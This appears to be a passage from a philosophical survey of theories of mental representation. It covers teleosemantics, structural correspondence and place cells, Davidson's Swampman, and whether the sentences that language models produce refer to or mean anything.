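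This is a point in Neander's favour for perception, but her theory doesn't extend easily beyond it. Millikan points out that a thought about tomorrow is never caused by tomorrow. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, notes that Neander limits her theory to low-level states that don't involve concepts. So neither theory has been shown to work for everything from the frog's cell to a person's thoughts about next week. Collier also compares Neander's theory with a rival on which R has the function of *varying with* F, whether or not F causes it. The two could give different results for an animal that takes shelter when it senses a drop in air pressure. The drop comes with a storm that hasn't arrived yet, so the animal's state might have the function of varying with the storm, but the storm can't have caused it.

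Philosophers disagree over how much these theories have achieved. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, who said it was accepted wisdom there that the whole project had failed and that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought the theories had made important progress.

### Mirrored relations

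In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) writes, "I'm tired of the disjunction problem," and proposes to start from error instead. He separates a representation's content from its *target*, which is what a system uses it to represent on a particular occasion. In one example, a chess program looks two moves ahead and needs to represent the position it would reach. It mistakenly represents a different position, which is a stalemate, and so it rejects a good move. The target is the position the program would have reached, and the content is the stalemate. The error is the mismatch between them, so whatever fixes the content has to be independent of whatever fixes the target.

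For Cummins, a representation's target depends on its function. The program uses the representation to stand for the position after the two moves, whichever position the representation shows. The content depends on structure. A map has its content because the spatial relations among its points match those among places on the ground. On this view, the accidental map of London with a missing bridge may not be wrong about anything. It might have a content, a certain layout of streets and bridges, but it has no target because nobody has used it to represent anything.

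Could the structure of the accidental map be enough for content, though? Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives an exact definition of structural correspondence. Take a relation V among vehicles, such as being within 5 cm of each other on a map, and a relation H among the things represented, such as being within 5 km of each other on the ground. There is a structural correspondence if some function f pairs every vehicle with a thing, leaves no thing out, and makes this true for all pairs of vehicles:

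V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

This is extremely easy to satisfy. Take four brain states, a, b, c and d, and four monkeys, Ann, Bea, Cal and Dot, ranked from highest to lowest. We can pair the states with the monkeys in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Choose any of these, say a with Cal, b with Ann, c with Dot and d with Bea. Say that V holds between two states whenever the monkey paired with the first outranks the monkey paired with the second. V then holds between b and each of the others, between d and a, between d and c, and between a and c, so the brain states mirror the monkeys' ranking perfectly.

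We would have got the same result with any of the other 23 pairings, and with any other relation among the monkeys, such as who grooms whom. If a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible relations among four monkeys, and we can copy each of them back onto the states. So if we say that *some* relation among the states mirrors the monkeys' ranking, we are saying only that there are enough states. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world and not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that we would then know little more than how many things there are.

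Shea makes the same point with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London. Under certain mappings, they corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. If such correspondences were enough for content, the accidental map on the beach would be about London, but so would any large enough heap of gravel. Shea thinks that accepting only natural relations, such as distance, would be too demanding, and that we would still need a principled reason for excluding invented ones like V.

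### How use removes the coincidences

*Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* suggests that a correspondence helps fix content only if it is *used*, and so usable. Shea's book develops this idea, counting a correspondence as "exploitable" only if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles and the relation in the world matters to what the system does. Map users can easily see how far apart two dots are, and distances on the ground matter to them. The pebbles fail this test because nobody responds to the contrived relation that matches them with India.

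The relation among the vehicles also has to exist independently of how the system reacts to them. Otherwise we could invent a relation from the reactions, by calling two states "close" whenever the system responds to them similarly, and correspondences would again be easy to find.

Shea's main example is the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains "place cells", each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. One might fire in the top right corner of a box and another halfway down the left side. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another. While it rests, the cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken, and before it sets off, they often fire in a sequence that matches a route to food.

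The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. Shea simplifies by supposing that the brain runs through several sequences and picks the shortest. If one route to the food activates six cells and another activates nine, the rat takes the first. This usually works because cells that activate each other stand for places near each other. Nearness matters to a rat trying to reach food, and the brain is sensitive to which cells activate which, though not to the cells' colour or their position within a layer of the hippocampus.

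By contrast, the vervets' calls don't represent how high off the ground the predators are. Eagles are usually higher than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the three calls that mirrors this order. But the monkeys respond to each call by itself, without comparing it with the others. Their responses depend on the link between each call and its predator, so the correspondence with height is a coincidence.

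An exploitable correspondence gives a state content only if it also helps explain how the system performs what Shea calls a task function. A task function is an outcome that the system can bring about in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival has stabilised. The rat can reach the food from many starting points and by different routes, and it keeps going there because it found food there before. The correspondence between cells and places helps explain this success, so Shea concludes that when two cells activate each other, this represents that their places are close together.

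These conditions exclude most chance matches. If a rat's cells once fired in an order that happened to match a route, and the rat found food as a result, that success alone wouldn't show that it could reach the food from elsewhere. But if the rat learned from its success and kept using the pattern, the lucky match could acquire content. Shea makes a similar point about Cummins's example of a car that steers by a groove. The groove has content only if it helps the car perform a function. Getting to the end of a track could be that function if somebody designed the car to do this and it could do so from a range of starting points. A crack in a block of wood that happened to guide the car around one bend wouldn't meet this condition.

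Structure alone usually doesn't determine which thing a state is about. If the box is square and empty, a pattern of connections among cells that fits it will fit just as well after a quarter turn or a reflection. There are eight equally good ways to match the cells with places, so the connections don't determine which cell stands for the top right corner. In Shea's account, information settles this, because one of the cells fires when the rat is in that corner. But once most of the cells have places, the structure can supply the rest. If scientists could add a cell that was connected to its neighbours but didn't respond to the rat's location, it would represent the place those connections implied, just as an unlabelled dot on a map picks out a spot by its distance from the other dots.

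In the rat's case, structure adds something to information, use and function, although Artiga (2026) argues that, however we interpret structural representation, it is unclear that it can play the role recent theories have given it. The place cells' individual links with places would explain only how the rat knew where it was. To explain how it could choose the shorter route before taking a step, we also have to mention that the connections among the cells match the layout of the box.

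## Would an accidental duplicate of a person think about anything?

According to Shea and Millikan, a brain state is about something partly because of past selection or learning. An exact copy of a person that formed by chance would have an identical brain but not that past, so their theories seem to imply that its brain states would at first be about nothing.

### Davidson's Swampman

Donald Davidson told the best-known story of this kind in "Knowing One's Own Mind", a 1987 essay reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, seems to greet his friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

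Davidson thinks there is still a difference. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and he can't remember the house. He makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it in a setting that would give it a meaning. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes, or have any thoughts.

Davidson's reason comes from Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different substance. A woman on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth both say "water", but each is talking about the liquid she learned the word from. If a word refers to a liquid because of the speaker's past contact with it, Swampman's words refer to nothing, because he has had no past contact with anything. Davidson still holds that thoughts are states of the body, not something outside the head, but he thinks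 we identify them partly by their causes. Similarly, a footprint is a hollow in the mud, but a hollow of the same shape isn't a footprint if rain made it.

Millikan had described a similar duplicate in 1984, formed when randomly moving molecules came together. She also denied that it would have beliefs or hopes, but her concern was that it has no evolutionary past, whereas Davidson's was that Swampman has no personal past.

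### Three claims that can't all be true

Swampman makes trouble because each of these claims is attractive:

1. Swampman came about by accident, so no selection, learning or contact with the world has shaped his brain.
2. Swampman thinks about things from his first moment.
3. Nothing that came about in this way is about anything, unless someone adopts it as a representation.

The ant's line makes the last claim attractive, since its accidental origin seems to be why it isn't a picture of Churchill. But Swampman does much more than a line in the sand. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022), a leading defender of teleosemantics, has some doubts about whether a swamp duplicate of himself could think about his wife or Nelson's Column, since it has never had contact with them. Even so, he admits that it seems odd to deny that the duplicate could represent the wetness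 of the water it is standing in.

Davidson and Millikan deny that Swampman has thoughts when he first appears. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality accept that he does, since his experiences would presumably be just like Davidson's. They therefore have to reject the claim that accidental things are never about anything, and they can say that we were wrong to generalize from the ant's line because marks have no experiences. An interpretationist who cared only about present behaviour would also reject that claim.

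Hardly anyone denies that Swampman came about by accident, since the story stipulates it. But Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, first published in 1996, suggests half-jokingly that the story may be impossible. Biologists tell her that molecules like haemoglobin don't form when amino acids simply collide, because each one needs a long series of reactions in the right order. Physics might allow another route, in which every molecule of a decomposed body reverses direction and the body slowly reassembles. But the resulting man would run backwards. His cells would grow younger, and his "memories" would be of movements he was about to make. The story is therefore hard to tell in detail, but the conflict remains as long as a duplicate that runs forwards is possible at all.

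### Is it only a question of words?

Perhaps the two sides disagree only about how to use the word "think". Millikan takes this worry seriously and illustrates it with William James's story about campers who argued over whether one of them had gone around a squirrel. He had circled its tree, but the squirrel had kept its belly towards him the whole time, so he had been to the north, south, east and west of it but never behind it. Going around something usually involves both, so the ordinary meaning of "around" doesn't settle the case. Similarly, a thinking person normally has an evolutionary history, a personal history and a certain arrangement of brain cells, and Swampman has only the arrangement.

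Millikan's answer relies on what she calls real kinds. The members of a real kind are alike for a good reason, so scientists can study a few and learn about the rest. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and natural selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Davidson belongs to the human kind for the same sort of reason. He also belongs to a kind with Swampman, because they have the same inner structure, so anyone who examined Swampman could work out that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But Millikan argues that the narrowest kind Swampman shares with other people is "physical object".

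Millikan considers the objection that we can learn about Swampman by studying humans. Humans salivate, so Davidson probably does, and so his copy probably does too. She accepts this inference but says that it holds only as a matter of logic, because nothing about being human explains why Swampman salivates.

That seems right, but things of different kinds can still share a property. A landslide can dam a river as well as engineers can, and a hydrologist can give the same explanation of how each dam holds back the water. Millikan needs a reason to think that having thoughts is more like being human than like holding back water.

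She argues that because natural selection didn't shape Swampman's brain for any function, nothing it does counts as working well or badly. Thinking is no more its function, she says, than making good soup for cannibals. She infers that he thinks "neither truly nor falsely", and therefore doesn't think at all. This argument will persuade only people who already believe that standards of truth come from biological functions. Others will say that if Swampman thinks a deep pool is a puddle, he is mistaken, even if his brain has no biological function.

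Millikan also attacks the main alternative, that Swampman's thoughts are about whatever he tends to respond to. Suppose he sees Elise, the sister of Davidson's wife, in the garden and takes her for the wife. To call this a mistake, we have to discount his response to Elise in favour of responses he would make in other situations, and we have to decide which situations count. He would fail to recognise the wife in a good enough disguise, and he might respond in the same way to a lookalike he met in Australia. At a testing ground for mechanical rabbits, the machines would make him think "rabbit".

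Counting only normal conditions doesn't help with Swampman, because what is normal for a person depends on what that person has learned. Millikan, unlike Putnam, has learned to tell beeches from elms at some distance. Swampman has learned nothing, so we can't say on this basis which conditions are normal for him.

This is a strong argument that Swampman's present tendencies don't pick out one particular woman, but a weaker argument that he has no thoughts at all. Millikan and Neander disagree about whether a frog's cell represents food or something small and dark, even though the frog has a full evolutionary history, and neither concludes that the cell represents nothing. If an evolutionary history can leave content partly unsettled, present tendencies might too, and Swampman's thoughts could still have content.

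### Is content like water?

According to Millikan, Karen Neander argues in *Swampman Meets Swampcow* that biologists define a species in a way that excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*, and that philosophers shouldn't meddle with the definition. By the same standard, a cow that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be a cow, however much it looked like one. Several defenders of teleosemantics have said something similar about content, namely that if a good scientific theory implies that Swampman has no beliefs, people should give up their intuition that he has some.

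In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), Papineau explains why he stopped arguing this way. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. Papineau's first thought was that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. But most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing people seems worse because they make plans and form relationships, and swamp people couldn't do either without beliefs and desires.

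Papineau agrees that eating them would be wrong, but he denies that this counts against teleosemantics. He compares beliefs with water. In everyday life, we recognise water as the clear, tasteless liquid that people can drink, and chemists discovered that this liquid is H₂O. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would be delighted to find a pool of XYZ, a liquid with a different composition that is just as good to drink, but their delight would not show that the chemists were wrong about water.

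In the same way, we recognise beliefs by their role in guiding action, and teleosemantics is a theory about which states play that role in the actual world. In an imaginary swamp world, states without a history might play it, and we would care about them because of what they did. Papineau adds that the theory doesn't have to deny that Swampman has beliefs. Whether he has them depends on whether we use "belief" for whatever plays the role in an imagined world or only for the kind of state that plays it in ours.

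This defence depends on Swampman not being real. Papineau accepts that teleosemantics would be false if there were plenty of actual swamp people. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that the defence fails because a similar objection can be made using real organisms.

The defence also makes the theory less ambitious. Asking whether the past is what *makes* a state about something means asking what would be true without that past. Millikan (2010), in *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman*, distrusts armchair answers to such questions because she thinks that how people apply a basic empirical word doesn't fix its meaning. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, replies that outlandish cases can still illustrate how scientists reason, much as some common experiments do. A psychologist might isolate one factor in reading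 by showing people words for a few hundredths of a second, even though nobody reads that way, and the Swampman case isolates history in a similar way.

Peter Schulte objects to the comparison. Two descriptions can always apply to the same thing without one giving the nature of the other. Being H₂O is what makes something water, because that chemical structure explains how water behaves. Water is also the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. A belief's history doesn't seem to explain what the belief does now. The brain's wiring explains that, and Swampman has the same wiring.

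In his 2022 paper, Papineau answers that the nature of a kind should explain why certain features go together across its members. Swallows, some bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, agile flight and large mouths or beaks because natural selection separately fitted each to catch insects in the air. Representing systems also share features. For example, they can usually detect the same thing from many different stimuli, and they adjust their responses through learning. Such systems evolved many times over, and similar selection pressures explain why they are alike. Papineau concludes that to represent is to have been selected in this way, and he now says firmly that Swampman wouldn't represent anything.

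This explains why representing systems resemble one another, but it doesn't follow that a system needs that history to represent anything. Papineau says that an animal counts as an aerial insectivore only if natural selection shaped it to be one. Suppose a swallow formed by chance and spent the summer catching flies on the wing. Most people would surely call it an aerial insectivore, since the term seems to describe how an animal feeds. If "represents" also describes what a system does, Papineau has explained why there are so many representing systems but hasn't shown that Swampman isn't one.

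### When Swampman starts to learn

Davidson thought Swampman would lack thoughts only until it had had time to acquire a causal history. In a footnote, he explains that he isn't denying that an accidental or artificial object could think.

Suppose the duplicate, on his first morning, opens the left-hand cupboard, where Davidson kept the coffee. He finds coffee there, and this strengthens a connection in his brain. A month later, the connection is still there partly because it has kept leading him to coffee. Philosophers who think learning can give brain states functions can say that the connection now represents where the coffee is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Justin Garson that would make such functions easier to acquire, because a brain would select connections simply by keeping some and losing others.

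Swampman's thoughts would acquire content unevenly. Millikan points out that Swampman may never have anything to do with molybdenum, so his "thoughts" about it might stay empty unless he picked up the word from people who knew the metal. If he reports an apparent memory on his first day, such as having bought his house years ago, what he says is neither true nor false, but the same sentence is false once he has learned what a house is.

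Anyone who accepts what Putnam says about Twin Earth already accepts that what a thought is about can differ while everything inside the thinker stays the same. They should find it less strange that a thought could go from being about nothing to being about coffee without feeling any different.

Millikan can't easily agree that a month of learning would be enough. She thinks that a person's evolutionary history determines *how* learning gives thoughts their objects, and Swampman's capacity to learn is itself an accident. One could reply that it doesn't matter how a process of selection began. The first things that evolved by natural selection didn't get their capacity to evolve from natural selection either.

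### Two meanings of "optimised"

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, defends a version of teleosemantics that isn't tied to biology. In his 2023 blog post *Teleosemantics!*, he proposes that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. He meant this to exclude accidental matches. It also explains why a map is about London and not the reverse, since the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the city.

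In late 2025 Demski wrote *Teleosemantics & Swampman* in response to a reader, James Diacoumis, who had said that Swampman's thoughts couldn't be meaningful on this theory. Demski distinguished two meanings of "optimised". A thing is *historically* optimised if some actual process, such as natural selection or a person's editing, made it fit. It is *structurally* optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose, whatever its past. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised from the start, but not historically.

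If structure is enough, though, other accidents will qualify too. There is so much gas in the universe that some of it will briefly drift into the shape "1+1=2". The assumption that gas spells out messages makes terrible predictions about gas in general, but Demski thinks the structural account probably can't exclude this case on those grounds, because we have to be able to judge things individually.

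A rough calculation shows why. If the patch of gas is divided into 100 cells, each equally likely to be dense or thin, random motion has a chance of 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30, of producing exactly this pattern. If the patch instead contained one of a million short truths, all equally likely, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in a million. For this one patch, assuming a message makes the pattern about 10^24 times more probable than assuming random motion does.

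Demski doesn't think either reading is clearly right. People who want to say that Swampman thinks can choose structure, but they must then accept that the gas means something. Anyone who finds that absurd can choose history and deny that Swampman's first thoughts refer to anything. Demski would mostly be willing to deny this if he had to choose history, since the case depends on a miracle. He adds that Swampman's brain would soon start optimising his thoughts as he looked around, whereas the gas would fall apart at once.

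He also considers whether the person who invents the thought experiment does the optimising. A commenter defends this idea by arguing that most English-speaking people who formed at random would have nonsensical memories, so we select Swampman when we imagine one whose memories are coherent. But a journalist who interviews only lottery winners also selects them, and that isn't why they won. Likewise, our choice of story doesn't affect anything in Swampman's brain.

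We may not have to choose between Demski's two options. Swampman and the gas also differ in what they would do next. If someone moves the coffee, Swampman will look for it and change his mind about where it is. If drifting gas happened to spell "it is raining", it wouldn't respond when the rain stopped. So an account of representation could ignore a system's past and still require something in the system to keep its states in line with the world.

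### A producer and a user, but no history

Diacoumis suggests something similar in the comments. He keeps Millikan's idea that a representation needs one mechanism that produces it and another that uses it, but drops the requirement that these mechanisms have a history of selection. On this view, the gas means nothing because no suitable mechanism produced it, and if someone reads it, the content comes from the reader. Swampman has all the mechanisms that Davidson had, so his thoughts have content immediately.

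On this proposal, accidental things can be about something, and it also explains why the opposite claim seemed plausible. The ant's line isn't about Churchill because it has no role in a system that makes such lines in response to him or uses them to deal with him, rather than because of how the line came about.

It is difficult to explain how an accidental duplicate could make an error. Another commenter remarks that it is hard to find anything in a thing's present structure that makes it *supposed* to do a job it is failing to do. Consider a chance duplicate of a frog that snaps at both flies and pellets. Millikan's reason for counting snaps at pellets as errors doesn't apply, because the duplicate has no ancestors. Diacoumis could borrow from the history-free theories that Papineau describes in his 2022 paper, on which a mechanism's function is what it contributes to the animal's flourishing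 now. On these theories, snapping at a pellet would still be an error, because flies feed the duplicate and pellets don't.

That works for a healthy frog. But suppose the duplicate's visual system is so badly damaged that it never helps the frog catch anything. In an ordinary frog, we could say that the system was failing to do what it evolved to do. The duplicate's system has never contributed anything, so it seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. Diacoumis could accept this result, since a system that has never helped an animal do anything is a doubtful case of representation.

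Diacoumis raises two other worries himself. First, several mechanisms might use the same state, and without a history it may be unclear which of them determines its content. Second, he suspects that he is moving towards the view that meaning depends only on what is inside the head. If so, he has to say that Swampman and an exact copy of him on Twin Earth have thoughts with the same content, even if one is standing in water and the other in a different liquid. Diacoumis could avoid this by letting Swampman's links to his surroundings help determine content, but then he would have to answer Millikan's question about which situations count.

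That question is easier to answer for some thoughts than for others. Swampman can step out of the water when he feels wet and check whether he is dry, so his present abilities might be enough for him to think about wetness. But nothing in his brain connects him to Davidson's wife more than to her lookalike in Australia. On his first evening, he could believe that he was standing in something wet but be unable to think about Davidson's wife in particular until he met or heard about her.

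## Do the sentences that language models produce mean anything?

Suppose a program picks tokens at random from a list of 50,000. Its chance of printing a particular ten-token sentence, such as one saying that Madrid is the capital of Spain, is 1 in 50,000^10, or about 1 in 10^47. A trained language model prints such a sentence easily. Even if it gave each token only an even chance of coming next, it would print the sentence about once in a thousand attempts (1 in 2^10). The difference comes from training, which adjusted the model's parameters to make its predictions match what people wrote, and people have often written that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

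So it is no accident that the model's output looks like an English sentence, whereas it would be an accident if an ant's trail or the marks left by a wave did. But this alone doesn't show that the sentence is about Madrid, because training selected for a match with text, not with Spain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak happens to sound like the word "rain". The croak's connection with rain is no accident, but its resemblance to the English word is, so the frog isn't speaking English. A language model, by contrast, resembles an English speaker for a reason, but its connection with the things that English words stand for is in dispute.

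What words mean in a language is their word meaning (or sentence meaning), and what a person means by using them on some occasion is speaker meaning. To assert something is to put it forward as true and so become answerable for it. When an actor in a play shouts that the theatre is on fire, his words have their ordinary English meaning, which is how the audience follows the plot. But he doesn't mean that the theatre is on fire, and he hasn't asserted it, so nobody can accuse him of lying. Most of the debate about language models concerns word meaning, and in particular whether "Madrid" in a model's output refers to the city.

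### Borrowing a name

The usual reason for doubt is that a model trained only on text has never encountered the things it writes about, such as cities. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a very intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but it couldn't connect the word with coconuts because it has never been on land.

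Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models Refer?*, reply that people often refer to things they know almost nothing about. Suppose Lucy has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that result. If Lucy repeats the sentence, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though her only real belief about "Peano" fits Gödel better. If ants left a trail in the shape of the same sentence, they would not have said anything.

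Lucy has hardly any knowledge or experience of Peano, so that can't be why she succeeds in referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think she succeeds because she belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. The same could be true of a model that learned the name from the same sentence. Its training data consists of words "with particular histories of meaningful use", not just shapes. They conclude that a model's words probably refer if the model counts as part of the community, and they think it probably does because it uses language in mostly ordinary ways.

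They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to repeat the claim about Peano, most people would take him to be referring to Peano. This is a good reply to the octopus example, because it suggests that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is less helpful if the problem is that language models have no mind, since Izzy presumably has one and wants to get out.

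Mandelkern and Linzen accept that Lucy may need to intend, in some undemanding sense, to use words as her community does. They find no clear argument that language models can or can't have this intention. Saul Kripke, whose account of names they draw on, did think an intention was necessary. On his account, someone first gives a thing a name, for example by naming a baby, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker has to intend to use it as the previous one did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has broken the chain that leads back to the emperor.

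Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that the names language models produce can refer even if the models have no intentions or other mental states. Koch notes that Kripke's condition can be read in several ways. It might require speakers to intend to follow earlier speakers, or only not to intend to depart from them. It might apply only when a speaker first picks up the name, or every time the speaker uses it.

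Any system without intentions, including the ant, meets the condition of not intending a new use for a name like "Peano". That condition is therefore not enough, and something must also connect later uses of the name to earlier ones. According to Koch, this connection comes from intentions in people and from design in language models, which developers build to use words as their training texts use them.

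A model can also pick up a name from a user. If someone types that Napoleon is her aardvark and asks what he eats, a reply that Napoleon eats termites is about the aardvark, not the emperor. Koch allows for this kind of borrowing, and notes that the new use stays within the conversation unless the developers later train the model on it.

### Does training continue the chain?

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) argues that Koch has misdescribed training. As Wheeler sees it, training uses internet posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about people and places. In the same way, a researcher could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, and what Kant meant would make no difference to the count.

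But such a count produces only a number, whereas a language model's output contains the names themselves, in the sort of place where the people who wrote the training texts would have put them. A process can preserve a word's meaning without responding to it. A photocopier responds only to light and dark patches, yet a copy of a page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. So the fact that training works on statistics doesn't settle whether names keep their reference.

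Wheeler supports his description by quoting ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. Those answers mostly restate public technical documents, so they are reasonable evidence about tokens and probabilities, but they are not good evidence about whether the chain of reference is broken, which is a philosophical question the documents don't settle.

Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, but he attributes this to the people who designed it. A thermostat's display of "70.3 F" is true when the thermostat works as its makers intended, though it has no intentions itself. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account. When their bank's computer sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's designers likewise intended it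 to give true and relevant answers, and that they succeeded. An accidental duplicate of the model that had never learned from anyone's text would print the same sentences, but none of them would be true, just as Davidson said that Swampman would mean nothing by his words.

Koch and Wheeler agree that a trained model's names can refer and that this requires some connection with human writers, but they disagree about how the connection works. Their accounts could differ in cases of error. Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats a name roughly as a detailed description of its bearer. Suppose a small model's only information about Peano was the sentence that Lucy read. If the description determined the reference, the model's "Peano" would seem to refer to Gödel, whereas on Koch's account it would refer to Peano. A large model has learned from so much text about Peano that the two accounts would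 rarely differ.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for the view that a model's output gets its meaning from its designers' purposes. Suppose one team builds a model to estimate how probable sentences are, and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. On this view, the second model might print meaningful sentences while the first printed only meaningless marks, even when the two outputs were the same. Lederman and Mahowald find this odd. Wheeler could accept it, since physically identical things can have different purposes, but he would have to say what happens when the first team's model starts answering questions.

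### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that a model's outputs can have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that her statement is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners reasonably understood it the other way.

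Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing settles what "bat" means in this reply, because the chatbot had no intention that could settle it. Readers assume it means the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. In effect, they pretend that a competent speaker of English wrote the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and think a reader could give the same kind of meaning to an ant's trail.

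It would be pure luck if "bat" appeared near "mammal" in an ant's trail. In the chatbot's answer, however, the words appear together because people who wrote about flying mammals put them together, and those people used "bat" to mean the animal. If outputs can inherit meanings from training texts at all, there is good reason to think this one inherited the animal sense of "bat".

The case is harder if a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" with no other text, because there might be no fact about which kind of bat the sentence is about. But a sentence undecided between two meanings isn't meaningless. On either reading, this one is about something stuck in a window and not about trains.

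Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore extend the argument beyond ambiguity. Any string of marks could mean infinitely many things in different possible languages. Conventions give the string a meaning in English, but something has to determine that a speaker is following those conventions and not others. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in Britain, but in Canada it is about footwear. They argue that a speaker's intention determines which conventions apply, so without an intention even an unambiguous word means nothing.

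These intentions don't have to be elaborate. A child can use "bat" without the concept of a convention. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal, connected with the word, and that a thought involving this concept leads her to speak.

The argument shows that something must connect a string with English in particular, but it is less clear that this has to be an intention. Training on English text also connects a model's outputs with English rather than with some merely possible language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider this reply, which they call "weak deference", and answer that borrowing a word's meaning requires an intention to borrow it, as Kripke said. Koch denies this, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise depends on whether only an intention can keep later uses of a word in line with earlier ones.

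They base the second premise on how language models work. Text is divided into tokens according to how often strings of characters occur, so tokens often aren't words, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing inside it marks its data as language. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, her directions come from her beliefs about the subway. They argue that a model has only information about which tokens go together.

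Some of these points are weaker than others. A network starts with the same vector for "bat" in every sentence, but its later layers mix in information from the surrounding tokens, so the activations at "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Whether such differences amount to anything like two concepts is a question about the model's internal states. People see and hear even though nothing about an electrical impulse in a nerve marks it as coming from the eye rather than the ear.

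Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that a model picks its next token partly at random, from options that may differ in meaning. But chance can decide which meaningful thing someone says. A traveller who can't choose between Paris and Rome might toss a coin and write the winning city's name on a form, and the name would still refer to that city.

They have a better objection to the idea that a name in a model's output refers to whatever caused most of its uses in the training data. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali caused most of the uses, then a chatbot that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer instead. An account based on inheritance has to let the immediate context matter, such as what the aardvark's owner told the chatbot about her pet. The chatbot presumably got the customer's name from his message or his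 file, just as the bank's computer got "Samuel" from a form, so the relevant chain of uses is the short one that goes back to the customer.

Some defenders of language models avoid the problem of reference by claiming that the meanings of some words depend on their relations to other words. Logical words are the best candidates. To mean *and* by "and", perhaps it is enough to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure. An AND-gate gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high, but it doesn't mean *and*. Following the pattern amounts to meaning *and* only if the items it joins are true or false. This seems right, and it implies that a model's "and" can mean what ours does only if at least some of its other words have meanings too.

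### Text as a photocopy

Lederman and Mahowald develop a position between these two, which they call "bibliotechnism". On this view, a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, but its text can still have meaning in the way that a photocopy does. The view builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models with libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already written. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, as it does in every printed copy of the biography. If a page of the biography blows into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, the copy is about Shakespeare too.

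But a language model also prints sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could inherit a meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with a simpler program, which copies out words at random from a large collection of texts. Each "Shakespeare" that it prints is a copy of a word that somebody wrote, so it refers to the poet. But they judge that if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only chance would have put the words in that order, even though each was copied from something a person wrote.

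Another program takes a sentence that somebody has written and swaps the name in it for another. It might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it seems meaningful. The difference is that this program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence, which acts as "glue" between the words.

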